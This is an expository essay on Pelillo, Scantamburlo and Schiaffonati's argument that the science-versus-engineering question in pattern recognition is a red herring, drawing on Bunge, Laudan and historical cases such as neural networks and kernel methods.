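# Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati on whether pattern recognition is science or engineering

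## The dispute over what kind of field pattern recognition is

Pattern recognition is the study and building of systems that find regularities in data and use them, for instance to sort items into classes. It overlaps heavily with machine learning, the study of programs that improve with examples. People in the field have long disagreed about whether their work is science (finding out how things are) or engineering (making things that do a job). Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati (2015), in *Pattern recognition between science and engineering*, argued that the two are less distinct than most people think.

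A machine that reads handwritten digits has all the usual parts of a pattern recognition system. Its builders first collect examples, say several thousand scanned digits, each labelled from 0 to 9 by a person. They then decide whether to represent a digit as the raw grid of light and dark cells or as a few features, which are measured properties such as the number of closed loops (an 8 has two, a 0 has one, a 7 usually has none). A learning procedure uses the labelled examples to fix a classifier, a rule that assigns an item to a class. Finally, the builders run the classifier on digits outside the examples and count the mistakes.

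That last step matters because no collection of examples can be complete. A grid of 16 by 16 cells, each either black or white, has 2^256 possible states, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros. A program that could only look up stored pictures would fail on almost every new picture of a 3. The builders want generalization, which is good performance on cases outside the training examples. Some tasks also lack labels. In clustering, a program groups items by similarity without being given the correct answers.

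One of the simplest classifiers finds the stored example most similar to the new digit and copies its label. Duin and Pękalska, in *The Science of Pattern Recognition. Achievements and Perspectives*, note that this "nearest neighbour" rule works well in practice, and that as the number of examples grows, its error rate comes to at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could reach. Yet they deny that it learns what a 3 is, or that it generalizes at all, because it only compares each new item with every stored example. The dispute starts roughly here, since this objection may not matter to someone who only needs to sort mail but matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what recognition is.

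### The authors and their paper

Marcello Pelillo, a computer scientist at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, works on machine learning, pattern recognition and computer vision. He ran a workshop in 2011 and a tutorial in 2014 on the philosophical aspects of machine learning and pattern recognition. Teresa Scantamburlo studied computer science and computing for the humanities, and completed her doctorate under Pelillo in 2014, according to biographies Ca' Foscari published for a 2016 tutorial. Viola Schiaffonati was at the Politecnico di Milano when the three began presenting this work together.

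Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati first addressed computer science as a whole, in *Computer Science between Science and Technology* (2013), a talk at a Paris conference on the history and philosophy of computing. They observed that most people now accept that computer science is partly scientific, partly mathematical and partly technological, but that the habit of treating science and technology as mutually exclusive persisted in machine learning and pattern recognition. The first chapter of Scantamburlo's doctoral thesis, *Philosophical Aspects in Pattern Recognition Research* (2014), is about that exception. In the preface, she traces the chapter to the collaboration and the Paris talk. The 2015 paper has the same narrower subject. According to its abstract, it also reflects on what "progress" means in the field, a theme absent from the talk's abstract.

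The paper opened a special issue of *Pattern Recognition Letters* that Pelillo edited. In his editorial, *Special Issue on Philosophical Aspects of Pattern Recognition*, Pelillo (2015) reports that nine of 19 submissions were accepted and that the reviewers included professional philosophers. He writes that early researchers were interested in philosophical questions, but that attention then moved almost entirely to algorithms and applications. He finds this shift understandable in a period of rapid problem-solving but thinks it can also delay deeper progress. He also summarizes the opening paper. Because he co-wrote that paper, his summary is a good guide to its claims but not an independent judgment of whether it succeeds.

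Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati wanted to reopen a discussion, but judging by citations, few people joined in. The University of Trieste's repository page for their paper shows three citations in Scopus and one in the ISI index. The page doesn't date these counts, and citation databases miss many books and theses, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

### Engineering, or the science of a natural ability

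Theo Pavlidis, whom Scantamburlo counts among the fathers of the field, states the engineering view most plainly. He holds that pattern recognition is engineering because its practitioners try to design machines for particular jobs, such as reading documents, counting blood cells and inspecting parts. In his view, they must understand the "physics" of each job and pick suitable tools for it. He calls it "futile" to look for general mathematical techniques that solve every problem. Pavlidis liked cases in which designers had made a problem easier instead of solving it in its original form. Bar codes are far easier for a machine to read than print because people designed them for machines and built in codes that detect and correct errors. Early handheld computers accepted handwriting because their makers asked users to form each letter in a prescribed way.

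Pavlidis makes two claims that need different support. The first concerns the aim of the work, and it is hard to deny that many people in the field do aim to build working machines. But that doesn't settle what kind of knowledge the work produces, and Pavlidis himself asks for understanding of the problem before any choice of tools. His second claim, a prediction that general techniques will not be found, has held up less well. Duin and Pękalska were already describing neural networks, layered systems of simple adjustable units, as among the most general tools available, and versions of them are now used to read documents, transcribe speech and label photographs.

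Robert Duin and Elżbieta Pękalska accept that pattern recognition has an engineering side, but hold that it is also a science because it studies a natural phenomenon, the ability of people, and perhaps other animals, to notice patterns and use them to identify things they have never met before. A small child recognizes a new ball because it resembles earlier ones, and a dog knows its owner by the footsteps. How this works is a scientific question, and one way to study it is to build an artificial system that does roughly the same thing and see where it falls short.

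Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati draw a comparison with birds and aeroplanes. Planes fly faster than birds but are far less autonomous. Someone who builds a plane is studying flight more than birds, and can learn about flight by departing from the bird's design, as the makers of fixed wings did. Later questions about heavy loads, long distances and noise lead gradually away from the original scientific question and into engineering proper. Science and engineering are therefore different activities, but no one could say exactly when an aircraft builder moved from one to the other.

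The comparison supports slightly less than Duin and Pękalska's claim that building recognition systems yields understanding of what is needed to recognize patterns. A working plane shows that fixed wings are enough for flight, but not that they are necessary or how a bird stays up. Likewise, a digit reader shows one way recognition can happen. Claims about what any recognizer must have need a different kind of argument. The best-known example comes from Satosi Watanabe, whose work represents an older and broader idea of the field.

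According to Watanabe's "ugly duckling theorem", which Duin and Pękalska discuss, any two objects of different kinds are as alike as any other two if every description counts equally. Suppose that two yes-or-no properties, black and large, describe every object. There are then four kinds of object. Each logical combination of these properties ("black", "black or large", "large but not black" and so on) picks out a subset of the four kinds, so there are 2^4 = 16 descriptions. For any two different kinds, exactly four of the 16 descriptions are true of both, so a duckling resembles a swan as much as one sort of swan resembles another. The same holds for any number of properties. A system therefore cannot learn anything from examples until someone, or something, has given certain properties more weight than others.

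Duin and Pękalska conclude that generalizing from examples is impossible without prior knowledge. They reach the same conclusion through David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, by which all classifiers, including random guessing, do equally well when averaged over all possible classification problems. These results bear on both sides of the dispute. They are as general as anything in the field, and proving them doesn't require a particular application, such as reading documents or counting blood cells. But they also give a reason for Pavlidis's warning, an engineer's rule of thumb, against techniques that solve everything. The theorem rules out only a method that works with no assumptions, not one whose assumptions happen to suit a great many real problems.

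Defenders of the scientific view generally don't deny what Pavlidis sees. A post on the pattern recognition blog 37 Steps (2012) calls the field a science because it studies generalization, while another post there describes it as "mainly an engineering field" with underlying scientific theories. The object of the science is also not quite settled. In *The Origin of Patterns*, Duin (2021) argues that people, rather than the laws of nature, create patterns when they model the outside world in their minds. If he is right, the science is mainly about minds and other recognizers, and only indirectly about regularities in the world.

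### Narrow and broad views

Scantamburlo loosely groups such attitudes into two general views of the discipline. On the narrow view, pattern recognition is a set of engineering techniques. Definitions of this kind describe estimating densities and dividing a space into regions, one for each class, or they list applications such as lip-reading and document search. On the broad view, pattern recognition is a general phenomenon found in minds, nature and machines, and designing techniques is one part of studying it. She cites Christopher Bishop's popular textbook definition, "the automatic discovery of regularities in data through the use of computer algorithms", as the usual starting point in artificial intelligence. That definition mentions only computers, so it excludes pattern recognition by animals, such as a bee looking for flowers.

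Watanabe is her chief example of the broad view. He treated perception, the forming of categories, statistical decisions and the analysis of structure as aspects of one subject, and he described recognition as discerning one thing in a field of many parts. He also looked for the assumptions behind ordinary techniques. Pelillo's lecture slides, *Through the Philosopher's Glass* (2017), quote Watanabe's 1985 remark that "under all works of pattern recognition lies tacitly the Aristotelian view". He meant the view that the world consists of separate objects with stable attributes, some of which determine an object's class. Someone who builds a system to recognize an 8 by counting its loops relies on this view, usually without having chosen it.

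Scantamburlo writes that the narrow view is now mainstream, although its holders seldom state it and tend to hold it more for convenience than on principle. She suspects, without offering data, that academic incentives play a part, because evaluation by citation counts would hinder anyone attempting work as interdisciplinary as Watanabe's.

Her more serious complaint is that people who call pattern recognition a science, or engineering, mostly leave both words undefined. Computer science went through a long argument about its status. Edsger Dijkstra stressed its abstract character and played down the machine, while others thought the word "science" in its name was a mistake. Pattern recognition had no comparable debate, so its members adopted the labels without working through the arguments. The complaint fits the positions above fairly well. Pavlidis calls the field engineering because of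 what its members are trying to make, while Duin and Pękalska call it a science because of what there is to study. Both could be right, and neither side says what would count against its view.

Scantamburlo's own headings have some of the same difficulty. She says that the narrow view led people to characterize the field as engineering, and the broad view as science. But how much researchers look at doesn't determine whether their aims are those of science or engineering. A statistician who proves theorems about density estimates, with no application in mind, works narrowly but is hardly an engineer.

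### The red herring, and a second dichotomy

In the title of the 2015 paper, "red herring", meaning a distraction, refers to the demand that pattern recognition be either science or engineering. Pelillo and colleagues write in the abstract that the two stand in "a kind of circular, symbiotic relationship". In their view, each contributes to the other, so anyone who insists on choosing between them will miss how the field works. Pelillo's editorial suggests that the demand persists because people assume science aims at truth and engineering at use, an opposition he says recent philosophy has largely left behind. Scantamburlo, who draws on the philosophers Mario Bunge and Larry Laudan to make her case, says explicitly that a strong interplay between science and engineering does not remove their differences.

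The next article in the special issue, *On Unifiers, Diversifiers, and the Nature of Pattern Recognition* (Brown, 2015), borrows a distinction from the physicist Freeman Dyson. Unifiers look for general principles and like to leave the world seeming simpler, while diversifiers love details and are happy to leave it more complicated. Brown found that colleagues immediately mistook this for a more familiar split, such as theorists against experimenters or scientists against engineers. He uses counterexamples to show that it matches neither. The theoretical physicist John Wheeler was a diversifier, and James Joule, a careful experimenter, unified heat with mechanical and electrical phenomena. An engineer can also be a unifier if she cares more about what makes all bridges strong than about the one bridge she has to build.

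Dyson's labels describe pieces of work in pattern recognition better than they describe people. Brown concludes that pure unifiers and pure diversifiers are rare, and that many researchers change style from one day to the next. He expects "pockets of unification" but no single theory of the whole field, a view fairly close to Pavlidis's. He still thinks the labels are useful. Researchers can use them to see which style has served them well, and a funding body could use them to check how its effort is divided between unifying and diversifying, in science and in engineering separately.

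Brown's proposal to divide up research effort requires a way to distinguish science from engineering. He writes that science is primarily concerned with truth and engineering with utility. He adopts this distinction for simplicity and refers readers to the paper by Pelillo and colleagues for the real debate, although Pelillo's editorial describes the same opposition as largely surpassed. Brown's point about bridge-builders would hold under almost any definition of engineering, but his proposal depends on the definition because someone would have to classify each project as science or engineering.

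## The philosophical argument that science and engineering overlap

Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati set out to undermine Brown's working distinction, that science aims at truth and engineering at utility. People who accept this distinction usually also believe that technology is merely applied science, meaning that scientists find out how the world works and engineers use the results without adding any knowledge. A person can hold either belief without the other, since engineers might care only about making useful things and still learn a great deal that no scientist knew. The argument is much stronger against the belief that engineers add no knowledge than against the difference in aims.

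In their abstract, Pelillo and colleagues appeal to "recent developments" in the philosophy of technology and of science without naming any philosopher. Scantamburlo names them in her thesis, so the detailed steps of the argument are hers. She takes the idea that technology contains theories of its own from Mario Bunge, a physicist turned philosopher. She also draws on the philosopher of science Larry Laudan, who sees science as a way of solving problems. Engineers like to describe their own work in the same way.

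The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* gives a historical explanation for the low view of technology. Modern science grew out of philosophy in the seventeenth century, when Galileo, Newton and others answered questions that philosophers had been asking since antiquity. Engineers had no such connection with philosophers, who were slow to notice that technology raises its own questions, especially about what to do rather than what to believe. Scientists have held a low view of technology too. Scantamburlo quotes the philosopher Hans Poser's remark that they tend to see it as "a kind of science-less application of science". Poser's *On Structural Differences between Science and Engineering* treats engineering as a science, but one that has rules where other sciences have laws.

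When philosophers began to study technology more closely in the 1960s, Henryk Skolimowski proposed that science concerns what is and technology what is to be. Herbert Simon similarly wrote that the scientist asks how things are and the engineer how they ought to be. Bunge took the milder view that technology is applied science, but with theories as serious as those of science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these answers need not conflict. Engineers can have different aims from scientists and still work in much the same way. Scantamburlo accepts both the difference in aims and the similarity in method.

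### Bunge's theories of action

Bunge (1966), in *Technology as Applied Science*, complained that people who mistake technologies for crafts assume they contain no theory, and so cannot see how they really differ from pure science. He divided technological theories into substantive and operative ones. A substantive theory provides knowledge about the things people act on. Scantamburlo gives the example of applying the relativistic theory of gravitation to a spaceship launch. Physicists had the theory first, and engineers use it to plan the flight. An operative theory is about action itself, such as the decisions involved in making or running a machine. It originates in applied research, drawing little or nothing from physics or biology. Examples include theories of decision and planning, and queuing models.

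Suppose that planes reach an airport at random, averaging 50 an hour, and that landings take varying amounts of time, with the runway able to handle an average of 60 an hour. In the simplest queuing model, the average time between a plane's arrival and its clearing the runway is 1/(60 − 50) of an hour, or six minutes. With 55 planes an hour, it is 1/(60 − 55) of an hour, or twelve minutes. A ten percent rise in traffic doubles the time, a result that is far from obvious and would be very useful to an airport manager. The calculation doesn't depend on how planes fly, and the same formula works for calls to a help line.

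Such a theory looks much like a scientific one. It idealizes, uses abstract concepts such as probability, and, with the right data, yields predictions that can turn out wrong. Bunge concluded that operative theories apply the method of science to practical problems. Scantamburlo thinks most practical reasoning in pattern recognition takes this form, and gives the example of kernel methods, a family of techniques for separating classes that no straight boundary can separate.

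A single operative theory is enough to show that technology is not merely applied science, and queuing theory seems to be one. But an activity can share a method with science without being a science. In *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies*, Bunge (1999) defines technology as knowledge about designing, repairing and maintaining artificial systems with the help of basic science and mathematics, and he lists computer science and artificial intelligence among the technologies. He would apparently have been willing to say whether pattern recognition is science or engineering, a question that Pelillo, Scantamburlo and Schiaffonati call a red herring.

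In the same article, Bunge makes technology depend on science more than his account of operative theories suggests. He writes that every technological rule rests on a scientific law. If crime rises in proportion to unemployment, for example, one rule is to create jobs in order to reduce crime, and another is to ignore unemployment in order to increase crime. It is hard to see which scientific law the queuing formula rests on, since it combines mathematics with an assumption about arrivals, and his older category of operative theories fits it better.

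Bunge also held that a true theory can ground successful practice, but that a theory's practical success is "no objective index of its truth value", a phrase Scantamburlo quotes. Sailors who steer by the stars still treat the sky as a sphere turning around the Earth, and they reach port because this false theory is accurate enough for navigation.

Science and engineering can still have a "circular, symbiotic relationship", but this asymmetry limits what engineering can contribute to it. If practical success does not confirm theories, engineers must help scientists in other ways, such as by providing instruments, new questions or models to try out. Scantamburlo cites the philosopher Hans Radder, who observed that experiments depend on specially designed devices and often lead to new ones.

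Some philosophers would say that Bunge goes too far. In *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, Alan Musgrave discusses Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not broadly right about the world. Realists who accept this take a theory's success as a sign that it is at least roughly true. A weaker version of Bunge's point still holds, which is that everyday practical success is poor evidence of truth, even if some kinds of success are better evidence. A bridge may stand because its designers left generous safety margins, even if their theory was wrong, but a precise and surprising prediction is harder to get right by accident.

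### Laudan's problems and solutions

Laudan's central claim is that "science is essentially a problem-solving activity". For him, an empirical problem is anything about the natural world that strikes people as odd or in need of explanation, such as the fall of heavy bodies. Conceptual problems concern the theories devised to solve empirical problems, as when a theory is circular or inconsistent, or clashes with another theory that people have good reason to accept.

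An empirical problem need not correspond to a fact. Early members of the Royal Society of London believed sailors' stories about sea serpents and investigated the creatures' properties, so they had an empirical problem even though sea serpents did not exist. Some facts also pose no empirical problem. The philosopher Koertge (1981), in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, gives the example of chemists who believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Most of them did not think the gain in weight during burning deserved an explanation, so on Laudan's account it was not an empirical problem for their theory.

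For Laudan, a theory solves an empirical problem if, together with a description of the starting conditions, it entails at least an approximate statement of the puzzling fact. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but every couple of years it moves backward for some weeks. In Ptolemy's theory, Mars moves on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moves on a large circle around the Earth. When Mars is on the near side of the small circle, its backward motion on that circle is faster than the centre's forward motion, so an observer on Earth sees it reverse. Mars actually appears to reverse because the Earth overtakes it as both go around the Sun. Ptolemy's theory is false, but it entails the reversal, so by Laudan's definition it solved the problem.

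Laudan (1981), in *The Philosophy of Progress*, defended this separation of solving from truth against several critics. He argued that it is irrational to pursue a goal that people do not know how to reach, could not recognize if they reached it and cannot tell whether they are approaching. He thought true theories were such a goal. He still held that theories are true or false rather than mere calculating devices, that their terms are meant to refer to real things, and that theories about deep structure are preferable to ones that only summarize appearances. The philosopher D. H. Mellor had objected that entailment only passes on a theory's truth, so someone who gives up on truth has no reason to care what a theory entails. Laudan replied that entailment requires a theory to be true or false, but does not require anyone to know which it is.

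Scantamburlo then argues that what engineers and computer scientists work on when they design something can count as an empirical problem, because they take it to be an actual state of affairs. This is probably the weakest step in the argument. An astronomer puzzled by Mars wants a theory from which its motion follows, and does not try to change the planet. The builders of a digit reader want a machine that does not yet exist, and no derivation will satisfy them until the machine runs. Skolimowski's contrast between what is and what is to be clearly separates the two cases.

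A more modest version of the step seems right. People who design things keep running into empirical problems. If a machine that reads digits often mistakes a 4 for a 9, its builders face the question of why, and answering it may be the quickest way to fix the machine.

Laudan's definition also fits pattern recognition less easily than it fits astronomy. He admitted that his model covered only deductive problem-solving and that no one had yet developed a statistical version. When a classifier that is right on about 98 digits in 100 labels the next one a 3, it does not follow deductively that the digit is a 3. Scantamburlo stresses that solutions may be approximate, but an answer that is probably right differs from one that is approximately right, so applying Laudan's definition to the field still requires a statistical version of his model.

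### What a technical artifact embodies

Philosophers often distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and assign the first to science and the second to engineering. Scantamburlo reports this division but notes, as a reason to doubt it, that the Greek word *techne*, from which "technology" comes, already implied an understanding of why a practice works. The builders of a digit-recognition system need both kinds of knowledge. They know that an 8 has two closed loops, and they know how to choose a threshold so that the system does not count a smudge as a third loop.

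The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti found considerably more variety than this in engineering design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists his six categories: fundamental design concepts, criteria and specifications, theoretical tools, quantitative data, practical considerations and "design instrumentalities". According to the encyclopedia, only the theoretical tools and quantitative data match Bunge's substantive theories, and the status of the other four is much less clear. Bunge's division is therefore at best a first step towards describing what engineers know.

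One of Vincenti's fundamental design concepts is the operational principle, or how a device does its job. "This program tells an 8 from a 0 by counting loops" is a description, but it becomes advice for someone who wants to tell 8s from 0s. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright tended to think that advice of the form "if you want X, do Y" is neither true nor false, unlike the statement that Y is necessary for X. Ilkka Niiniluoto disagrees but does not say why. If Niiniluoto is right, some of what engineers know about use consists of truths, which makes the contrast between truth and use less sharp.

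Scantamburlo is mainly interested in the reasoning that goes into design, whereas Kroes and Meijers (2002), in *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts*, start from the thing designed. A technical artifact is a physical object with a function, and they argue that neither a physical nor a functional description of it can replace the other. A complete physical description of a digit reader would leave out that it is for reading digits. But calling it "a thing for reading digits" does not specify a mechanism, or guarantee that any mechanism could do the job.

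A function also sets a standard, so artifacts, unlike stones and clouds, can work well or badly. In *Technical Functions as Dispositions*, Peter Kroes argues that this separates functions from ordinary physical tendencies. Salt tends to dissolve in water. If a white lump did not dissolve, a chemist would conclude that it was not salt or that the water was already saturated, not that the lump was defective. But if a fuse is supposed to melt at 13 amps and doesn't, the fuse is defective, and there is no need to revise the account of what fuses are for. Van de Poel and Kroes (2006) write in *Technology and Normativity* that claims about proper use and malfunction are based on functions.

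When a digit classifier labels a 3 as an 8, every circuit in it may have behaved as physics requires. The output is a mistake only because the classifier's builders wanted it to identify the digit the writer meant. Counting errors therefore depends on the classifier's purpose. Why it makes those particular errors is a factual question, so people who study a classifier's failures need to know both what it is for and how it works.

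Standards of failure may not belong to engineering alone. Hearts have functions and can fail, although no one designed them, and a bee that lands on a painted flower has in some sense made a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have no broadly accepted account of function that covers both artifacts and organisms. This gap is awkward for anyone who takes the broad view of pattern recognition, because that view treats the bee and the machine as part of one subject.

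The Encyclopedia's distinction between knives and cutters raises a related difficulty. A knife works in a particular way, but wires, water jets and welding torches are cutters too, and no law of nature covers them all just because they cut. Similarly, the category "digit reader" can include a loop counter, a nearest-neighbour rule and a neural network, which have almost no mechanism in common. A general science of recognizers would therefore have to be about something more abstract than a shared mechanism, such as Watanabe's result about what any learner must assume.

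Vaccari (2011) argues that the research programme Kroes and Meijers began explains how people ascribe functions to artifacts better than it explains what artifacts are. He says it treats an artifact's material side only as a condition for realizing its function. The argument about pattern recognition doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it concerns what builders know, and Vaccari considers the programme valuable on that subject.

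### Shared methods and different aims

Scantamburlo keeps science and engineering distinct. She compares the scientist's disinterested search for knowledge and the engineer's search for efficiency to the two focal points of an ellipse, joined by an infinite series of neighbouring points. But the distances from any point on an ellipse to the two focal points add up to the same number, so moving closer to one means moving equally far from the other. The comparison therefore implies a trade-off, whereas she wants to describe cooperation. She no doubt means only that the change from one to the other is gradual.

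Since their 2013 talk, Pelillo and colleagues had claimed both that science and engineering shade into each other and that they cooperate. These are separate claims, however, and a person could accept either one and reject the other. Bees and flowers, for example, depend on each other but are easy to tell apart. Bunge's operative theories support the first claim, that the boundary is blurred, because they are technological in origin and scientific in method. Radder's point about instruments supports the second, that science and engineering depend on each other.

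Someone who thinks science and engineering are separate could accept all this and still insist that their aims differ. Scantamburlo would agree that they do. Her best answer is that a difference in aims does not determine the kind of knowledge produced, since a theorem proved in order to sort mail is still a theorem. Pelillo's editorial takes the bolder view that philosophers have mostly stopped opposing science to engineering. Bunge's position does not support this, because he thought that engineers make theories by the scientific method but judge them by a different test.

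### Bunge against Laudan

Scantamburlo notices that Bunge and Laudan both deny that a theory's success shows it to be true, a case Laudan argued at length in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*. But they draw nearly opposite conclusions. Bunge still holds that science aims at truth, so for him the difference between success and truth helps distinguish science from technology. Laudan concludes that science should not aim at truth at all, which largely removes that distinction.

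Scantamburlo therefore cannot fully accept both Laudan's and Bunge's accounts. If Laudan is right, no one can recognize a true theory, so Bunge's claim that successful practice rests on true theories does little to help people decide which theories to rely on. Laudan's account, in turn, omits what distinguishes science if Bunge is right.

She needs to accept only Bunge's claim that some theories originate in technology and Laudan's claim that a theory can solve a problem whether or not anyone knows it to be true. These claims are compatible and fairly easy to believe, but they are too weak to show that scientists don't seek truth. Bas van Fraassen, whom Musgrave also discusses, offers a middle position. He holds that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, whether or not they are true about the rest. That would bring the scientist's aim closer to the engineer's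 without giving up accuracy as a goal, though an engineer usually needs accuracy only over the range in which a device will operate.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Solving problems does not strictly make an activity scientific, because all science could be problem-solving without all problem-solving being science. If it did, the work of plumbers and tax lawyers would be scientific too, and calling pattern recognition a science would tell us very little. Yet Laudan himself goes some way towards accepting that the label tells us little. He calls the search for a line between science and non-science a pseudo-problem, finds the same aims and methods in history and philosophy as in physics, and thinks the important distinction is between well-founded and ill-founded claims. On this view, asking whether pattern recognition is a science is a distraction because asking it about any field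 is, not because of a special relationship between science and engineering.

Laudan draws a narrower line, between cognitive goals, such as understanding and reliable knowledge, and non-cognitive ones, such as a large salary. He holds that it is irrational to accept a theory because accepting it serves a non-cognitive goal. Sorting the mail is presumably a non-cognitive goal. Engineers can use a theory to sort mail without accepting it, so they need not be irrational, but their work then differs from science much as it did in the old picture.

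Koertge attacks Laudan's account of solutions as too generous. She asks whether an almanac solves the problem of when the moon will be full, and whether the theory that all snow is pink solves the problem of what colour snow is. In her most elaborate example, a madhouse inmate wonders why he is Napoleon. Another inmate tells him that he is the greatest person who ever lived, and that Napoleon was too. The conclusion follows by the madhouse's standards, and everyone is pleased. Laudan answered that he was ranking theories, not individual solutions. A theory must get credit for what it entails before anyone can compare its overall record with its rivals'.

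He answers the madhouse example better than the almanac example. In pattern recognition, the counterpart of an almanac is a program that only looks up stored pictures. It gives the right answer for every case observed so far, but people in the field reject it because they want generalization. Generalization is a stricter requirement than entailing past observations, and the field did not need Laudan to arrive at it.

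Citing a review by the philosopher Ernan McMullin, Scantamburlo concedes that Laudan's account may not work for the whole of science. She recommends it for understanding how science moves towards technology, especially in the way people do science in pattern recognition. This narrower claim avoids implying that all science resembles engineering, but it risks circularity. If the account applies only where science already resembles engineering, it cannot be independent evidence of the resemblance. That evidence would have to come from actual episodes in the field, in keeping with Laudan's own wish that his model be judged by its fit with the history of science.

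## Historical examples of science and engineering feeding each other

Scantamburlo takes her evidence from the recent history of pattern recognition and usually gives each episode only a few sentences. She calls the neural network the paradigmatic case. It began as a model of the brain, became a practical tool and then raised new questions about learning.

### Neural networks

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a switch that turns on when enough of its inputs are on. A cell with two inputs computes "and" if both must be on to activate it, or "or" if one is enough. A network of such cells can therefore carry out logical operations, which McCulloch and Pitts thought might help explain how brains think.

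Many researchers who returned to networks in the 1980s had other aims. A method called backpropagation let them train networks with several layers of cells. The program compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each connection would affect the error. It adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. Networks trained this way read handwritten zip codes and turned text into speech. Scantamburlo writes of the "(re)invention" of backpropagation, since earlier versions existed.

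These successes did not depend on any resemblance to the brain. Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, complained in *Nature* in 1989 that backpropagation was unlike anything known to happen in real neurons. By then, according to Scantamburlo, people in the field widely accepted that the networks were interesting computing devices rather than realistic models of the brain.

She adds that networks later prompted new scientific work on learning, and mentions deep learning, the study of networks with many layers. One puzzle is that a large network often has enough adjustable connections to memorize all its training examples, yet still does well on new ones. People can use a network to sort mail without solving this puzzle, but a theory of learning has to explain it.

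So ideas did travel in both directions, but the later questions are mostly about artificial networks, or learning in general, rather than the nerve cells that brain science studies. A better example of ideas returning to brain science is the more recent work in which neuroscientists compare trained networks with recordings from the visual cortex, but Scantamburlo does not discuss it.

### Bayesian methods and Markov chain Monte Carlo

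Bayesian methods began as a theory of how strongly a person should believe something, given the evidence. Suppose one in ten digits on envelopes is an 8, and a program finds two loops in 90 percent of 8s and, because of smudges, in 2 percent of other digits. Among 1,000 digits, it will find two loops in 90 of the 100 8s and 18 of the 900 others. If it finds two loops in a new digit, the probability that the digit is an 8 is 90/108, or about 83 percent. A reasonable person should be that confident, and an engineer can use the same number to decide whether to let the machine sort the letter or pass it to a clerk.

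Psychologists later took the engineers' improved methods back into the study of the mind. Scantamburlo cites work by Adam Sanborn, Thomas Griffiths and Daniel Navarro on how people sort things into categories. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would consider every possible grouping of the objects, but ten objects can be grouped in 115,975 ways and twenty in almost 52 trillion. If people reason roughly this way, they must take some shortcut.

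Markov chain Monte Carlo, which physicists devised in the 1950s to calculate the properties of matter, is one possible example. In a simple version, a program starts with any grouping and repeatedly proposes small random changes. It always accepts a change that leads to a more probable grouping. If the new grouping is half as probable, it accepts the change half the time. In the long run, the share of time it spends on each grouping equals that grouping's probability, so the program doesn't have to list every grouping.

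Scantamburlo points out that cognitive scientists want this method to connect ideal models of reasoning with actual psychological processes, while machine learning researchers want it to handle massive data sets and models with very many variables. If a program stops too early and makes the same mistakes as people, a psychologist might count the mistakes in its favour, but an engineer would want to remove them.

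She uses the example to support Laudan's view that what counts as a solution depends on the criteria people adopt. But it is also a problem for the claim that asking "science or engineering?" is a distraction, because nobody can tell whether the shortened program has succeeded without knowing whether its user is doing science or engineering.

### Kernel methods as an operative theory

Kernel methods are Scantamburlo's main example of what Bunge called an operative theory. To see how they work, suppose that every point of one class lies within two units of the centre of a sheet of paper, and the other class lies farther out. No straight line will separate the classes, but the circle a² + b² = 4 will, where a and b are a point's coordinates measured from the centre.

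Replacing each point (a, b) with the three numbers (a², √2·ab, b²) puts the boundary on a flat plane, where the first and third coordinates add up to 4. A method that can find only flat boundaries will now work.

Many such methods need only the dot product of each pair of data points, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For x = (1, 2) and z = (3, 1), the dot product is 1×3 + 2×1 = 5, and its square is 25. In the new space x becomes (1, 2√2, 4) and z becomes (9, 3√2, 1), and their dot product is 9 + 12 + 4, which is also 25. The two results agree for every pair of points, so a program can square the ordinary dot product instead of computing the new coordinates, a shortcut called the "kernel trick".

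The trick saves little work with two coordinates, but a digit on a 16 by 16 grid has 256, and a similar mapping that uses every product of five of them would give each digit about 9.5 billion new coordinates. With the trick, the program instead does 256 multiplications, adds the results and raises the total to the fifth power. However, the program has to compare examples in pairs, and 10,000 examples make about 50 million pairs.

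Scantamburlo calls the kernel trick an operative theory because it arose from the field's own problems of representing data and generalizing from them. The label fits fairly well, since the trick isn't about digits or any other physical thing. However, its mathematics is older than the field. In 1909, while studying integral equations, James Mercer proved the theorem that identifies which functions can serve as kernels. Applied researchers later put the theorem to a new use, so the case is at least as good an example of mathematics contributing to engineering as of engineers making theories.

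Scantamburlo observes that the kernel trick shifts a designer's attention from choosing features to choosing a measure of similarity. This raises the philosophical question of whether things are alike because they share properties, or whether people arrive at properties by grouping things they already find alike. Mattioli (2026), in *The Epistemology of Explainable AI*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Pelillo, explores the second possibility through the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to construct all scientific concepts from remembered similarities between experiences. Mattioli finds that most machine learning still starts from features.

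### Borrowed theories

Engineers sometimes borrow a scientific theory without caring whether it is true of their problem. Scantamburlo mentions the psychologist Irving Biederman's theory that people recognize objects by their component parts. Computer vision researchers used such models because they work well when the viewpoint changes, not because they fully explain recognition.

Her example from clustering uses evolutionary game theory, which explains how successful behaviours spread through a population. Researchers, including Pelillo, have used the theory to find groups of similar items. They treat each item as a behaviour and its similarity to the others as its payoff. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.9, while C has a similarity of only 0.1 to each of them. If all three start with a third of the population, one round of growth in proportion to payoff gives A and B 5/11 each and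 leaves C with 1/11. After more rounds C practically disappears, and A and B form the cluster. The method works even though the items it groups, such as scanned digits, don't actually compete to survive.

### What chosen examples can show

Scantamburlo writes that most technological progress in the field "springs from very scientific issues". Her examples cannot show that this is true of most progress, because she chose them to illustrate the point. Someone with the opposite view could begin with Pavlidis's bar codes, which contributed little to the science of recognition. A fairer test would trace the origins of successful systems on a list compiled by someone with no stake in the question. Even if that test supported her claim, it would show only that science and engineering depend on each other, not that they are hard to tell apart.

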